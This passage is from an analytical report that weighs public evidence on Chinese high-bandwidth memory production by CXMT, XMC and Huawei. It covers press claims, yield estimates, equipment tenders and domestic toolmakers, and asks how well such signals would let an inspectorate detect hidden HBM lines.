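In August 2024 DIGITIMES reported, probably wrongly, that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, about two years ahead of expectations. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed the claim but noted that reaching mass production with decent yields takes at least a year, and more likely two, after buying the tools. CXMT may have made some HBM2, but the November 2026 review still says that no Chinese manufacturer can produce HBM in volume.

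### How much HBM CXMT makes

Later reports agree that CXMT has an HBM programme but not on its size.

| Published | Claim about CXMT | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | HBM3 still in testing, mass production unlikely this year | Industry sources, from small orders for materials and parts |
| May 2026 | 60,000 wafers a month to go to HBM | Industry sources and earlier press reports |
| June 2026 | About 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 | Analysts' model, compared with CXMT's listing documents |
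| September 2026 | Small-volume production of HBM3E | Two unnamed people |
| October 2026 | Limited HBM3E production within two months, with yields of 20% to 30% | Two unnamed people |

The April report is the closest thing in the public record to the consumables evidence described earlier. ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* says that CXMT had aimed to commercialise HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but its orders for materials and parts were still sized for samples rather than production. CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei the previous autumn, according to DIGITIMES, and some reports then claimed that its yield was only slightly below Samsung's. The orders gave a much more accurate picture, assuming ZDNet Korea's sources described them correctly.

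The May and June figures are hard to reconcile. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that CXMT would switch 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects about half that many by the end of the year. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, by its analysts Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), estimates that HBM took about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or under 2%.

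Even that estimate is hard to reconcile with sample-sized orders. With 430 dies per wafer and the 25% overall yield that Wang and colleagues assume, 5,000 wafers a month would produce about 67,000 eight-die stacks, far more than customers need for testing. Perhaps most of the capacity was idle, or perhaps one of the two reports is wrong. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the machines' counters or the suppliers' books.

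Outsiders have learned almost nothing about HBM from company filings. CXMT's prospectus for its July 2026 Shanghai listing doesn't mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. About 99% of the company's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM. The remaining 1% of its $8.6 billion revenue would be about $86 million, which leaves room for a modest HBM business but doesn't show that one exists. Tongfu's filings mention only DRAM and flash packaging, although its reported HBM samples date from 2024. An inspectorate would therefore learn little from finding no mention of HBM in the accounts of companies under export controls.

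On 1 September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* relayed a report from The Information, an online technology publication. Risk production is an early run before the maker has fully qualified its process. The Investor, a Korean business site, carried the same report and noted that CXMT had not confirmed it, nor had Cambricon or Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the two companies said to be testing the memory. Both articles rest on the same two unnamed people, so the second does not corroborate the first.

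The yield figures have a similar weakness. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October Reuters report in The Standard, cites two people who put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix. A month earlier, DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* gave 25% to 30% for eight-layer HBM3 and named via formation as a main problem. SemiAnalysis's figure of 25%, also for HBM3, comes from a model that multiplies a 35% yield for the DRAM wafers by 70% for the stacking. The figures are similar, but they cover two different products, and people in the industry may be repeating published estimates. Outsiders also disagree on how CXMT joins its dies. ZDNet Korea says it melts all the solder joints at once, as SK Hynix does, while Wang and colleagues call the method debatable.

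If these yields are right, they make a line easier to notice. The earlier example of a hidden line processed 10,000 wafers a month on about ten etch chambers, grinders, bonders and debonders, with a yield of 60%. At a yield of 25%, producing the same number of working stacks would take 24,000 wafers a month and about 20 of those machines. Use of adhesive and grinding wheels would rise in proportion. A country new to HBM would therefore need more tools than Samsung or SK Hynix for the same output until its yields improved.

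The November review lists an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), that CXMT aims to complete by the end of 2026. Outsiders may be able to see this next step from the street. The review gives the plant's capacity as about 30,000 units a month. The units are probably wafers, because 30,000 eight-die stacks would need only a little over 2,000 wafers a month even at a 25% yield. If so, the figure matches the SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of the year, though the two may share a source.

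### XMC's public tender

XMC (Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing) is the clearest case of procurement revealing an HBM project. The company runs 300 mm factories that make image sensors, logic and a type of flash memory used to store device software. In March 2024 it invited bids for an HBM project, Chan reported at the time in *Chinese foundry to set up production line for HBM memory*. TrendForce reported in *XMC Initiates IPO Plan, Potentially Becoming China's First HBM Foundry* (2024) that XMC planned to install 16 sets of equipment and process more than 3,000 wafers a month. Reuters found matching details in Qichacha, a Chinese database of company records, which listed February 2024 as the planned start of construction.

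The tender disclosed the product, the number of machines, the capacity and the buyer, which is more than outsiders have ever had for CXMT. But they had this information because XMC labelled the project "HBM". The press reports don't identify the 16 machines. If XMC had bought the same machines without that label, an analyst would have seen a maker of 300 mm image sensors adding a small amount of capacity, and a purchase like that provides good cover.

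An inspectorate using a checklist based on today's HBM might also have missed the line. TrendForce describes the project as using XMC's technology for stacking several whole wafers, and a later Tom's Hardware article says that XMC drew on hybrid bonding technology from its then parent, the flash maker YMTC. If XMC bonds whole wafers permanently, it may not need temporary bonders or debonders, in which case watching for debonder orders would not lead an inspectorate to Wuhan.

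The tender was also a poor guide to what happened next. The later Tom's Hardware article says that XMC bought the equipment, and Shilov reports in *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* that XMC started ramping up HBM2 production in March 2024, the month of the tender. XMC could not have built the line before receiving bids for its equipment, so Shilov may have mistaken the tender for the start of production. Although the tender named HBM openly, the November 2026 review says that the line has been under construction since early 2024 and that no production has been confirmed.

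### Huawei's memory without a maker

Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI accelerators but has no memory factory. In April 2024 The Information reported that Huawei was leading a group of companies, including the sanctioned DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua, that aimed to make HBM. Reuters' sources said the goal was to make HBM2 by 2026. That July the South China Morning Post, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei had teamed up with XMC. Huawei called this a rumour, and XMC said there was no such collaboration.

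Huawei then announced two proprietary kinds of HBM in September 2025, and in March 2026 it launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with 112 GB of the first kind. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) says that outsiders don't know who supplies the memory. In September, a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, noted that Huawei hadn't explained where or how the memory was made. The maker was still unnamed in November, months after the cards went on sale.

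There are several candidates for Huawei's HBM partner. An article reposted on SoylentNews in May names CXMT but gives no evidence. Fujian Jinhua sells about 90% of its output to Huawei, but that output is DDR4, an older kind of ordinary DRAM, and nobody has shown that the company can make HBM. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company that Huawei reportedly backs, hasn't finished its factory, and the analyst Jim Handy doubts its planned process could make HBM.

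Chinese accelerators may also use foreign memory. Wang and colleagues report that some HBM reaches China inside partly assembled modules, from which companies remove the stacks and mount them on Chinese processors. A Chinese accelerator with HBM is therefore not proof that the HBM was made in China. Huawei calls the memory in its Ascend 950 series "proprietary", which counts against this explanation for those chips, but this is the company's own claim.

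A teardown could probably identify the maker of the Ascend 950's memory, but no published one seems to have done so. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had opened samples of an earlier Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910C, and found HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix. The firm also has CXMT's dies for comparison. Its analyst Jeongdong Choe told Tom's Hardware that the smallest features of the memory cells on CXMT's current main process measured 14.8 nm. Identifying the maker would still not identify the factory, because CXMT alone runs three DRAM factories in two cities.

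In November the preliminary programme of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, a leading chip-design meeting, listed a new Huawei design with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. The Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) says Huawei stacks five whole wafers on a base die and bonds them directly instead of using through-silicon vias. Signals still have to cross the silicon of the middle wafers, so the design probably replaces the solder joints and keeps some form of via, perhaps a much shallower one. UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface*, citing the Korea Herald, says it is unknown how far Huawei has got or whether it can make the chips economically.

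Because whole-wafer bonding can't leave out bad dies, this design would need much better DRAM wafers than CXMT is thought to have. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM wafers, only about 0.5% of five-wafer stacks would have no bad die, if failures were independent. Spare circuits would improve this, but not enough to make the line practical. A published design is therefore weak evidence of production, though it gives an inspectorate a reason to watch for permanent bonders, as at XMC.

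No published report traces Huawei's memory through a purchase of via etchers, grinders or temporary bonders. Informants gave the first sign, and Huawei's own announcements confirmed that the memory existed.

### Buying the tools at home

Nikkei and Reuters learned of CXMT's early orders partly because the sellers were in America, Japan and Korea. Chinese toolmakers now offer machines for most of the same steps. TrendForce's *HBM Etching Equipment Said to Enter a Super Cycle* (2026) lists NAURA for deep silicon etching, film deposition and electroplating, and Maxwell for hybrid bonding. It credits U-Precision with polishing, thinning and dicing machines that several leading customers already use. Hwatsing, the grinder-polisher maker, sells a very similar range, so the article may have confused the two companies. It lists no temporary bonders, but Kingsemi and the Shanghai firm described earlier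 sell them.

In June 2025 AMEC, NAURA's main Chinese rival in etching, told investors on an online Q&A platform that it had launched a via etcher able to support mass production, according to TrendForce's *Three Semiconductor Makers Accelerate the Development of HBM & Advanced Packaging Equipment* (2025). The same article describes copper-plating machines for vias from ACM Research, whose operations are mainly in Shanghai.

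These are sellers' claims, and sellers have a reason to link themselves to HBM. Tongfu's shares, for example, rose 8% on the day Reuters reported its work with CXMT. None of the statements gives the etch rate, depth variation or aspect ratio that the American export control uses, or names a Chinese HBM maker as a customer. Some of the machines may not go to Chinese lines, since TrendForce, citing the Chinese site ijiwei, reports that SK Hynix and Micron use ACM's cleaning technology in their own HBM production.

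Market data suggest that Chinese toolmakers are real competitors for some of these tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose by 8 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, almost entirely because of Hwatsing. China's share of the market for etching and cleaning tools rose by 6 points. Neither figure separates the machines needed for HBM from the rest.

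Foreign records don't include machines that Chinese firms buy at home. The flagging rule in the earlier example, which required a site to have received both a deep etcher and a debonder, caught 80% of hidden HBM sites. Suppose every site has a 30% chance of buying each of these tools from a maker that doesn't report its sales. Both purchases would then be visible only 49% of the time, and the rule would catch only about 39% of hidden sites. False flags would fall by the same proportion, so a flagged site would be no less likely to be making HBM than before.

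That assumes hidden and innocent sites buy Chinese tools equally often, but a hidden line has a stronger reason to buy at home, and export controls strengthen that reason. The American licence requirement for via etchers may slow a Chinese HBM line, but it also pushes the order from Lam to NAURA or AMEC, where no foreign official will see it. China would presumably share its toolmakers' records only in return for the same access to Lam's and DISCO's records.

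A production line that mixes Chinese and foreign tools would still leave traces. If a factory uses a Chinese etcher and a Japanese grinder, the grinder appears in DISCO's sales records. Even if every machine is Chinese, a foreign supplier of adhesives or moulding compound may see its orders grow. ZDNet Korea's April 2026 report shows that people in the industry notice the size of such orders.

### How far the Chinese case can be trusted as a test

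None of these companies had promised not to make HBM, and no treaty required them to declare a production line or admit inspectors. They also had commercial reasons to be visible, since XMC needed bidders, CXMT needed customers to test its samples, and Huawei wanted to sell accelerators. A state breaking a treaty would avoid open tenders and product launches, so its HBM production would be harder to detect than theirs.

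Governments know more than newspapers do. If Washington licensed Applied Materials and Lam to supply CXMT in mid-2023, American officials had applications listing the machines and their stated use months before Nikkei reported anything. They may also have had unpublished intelligence. An inspectorate with suppliers' order files would start with better information than the reporters had.

CXMT hasn't published its HBM output or yield, so outsiders can't check the estimates. If there is a fourth programme that nobody has noticed, it is missing from the record, and outside observers may look better at finding such programmes than they are. Cambricon and T-Head could begin using CXMT's HBM3E in products in 2027, if their tests go well. Teardowns of those products would give the first independent check on the past year's reports.
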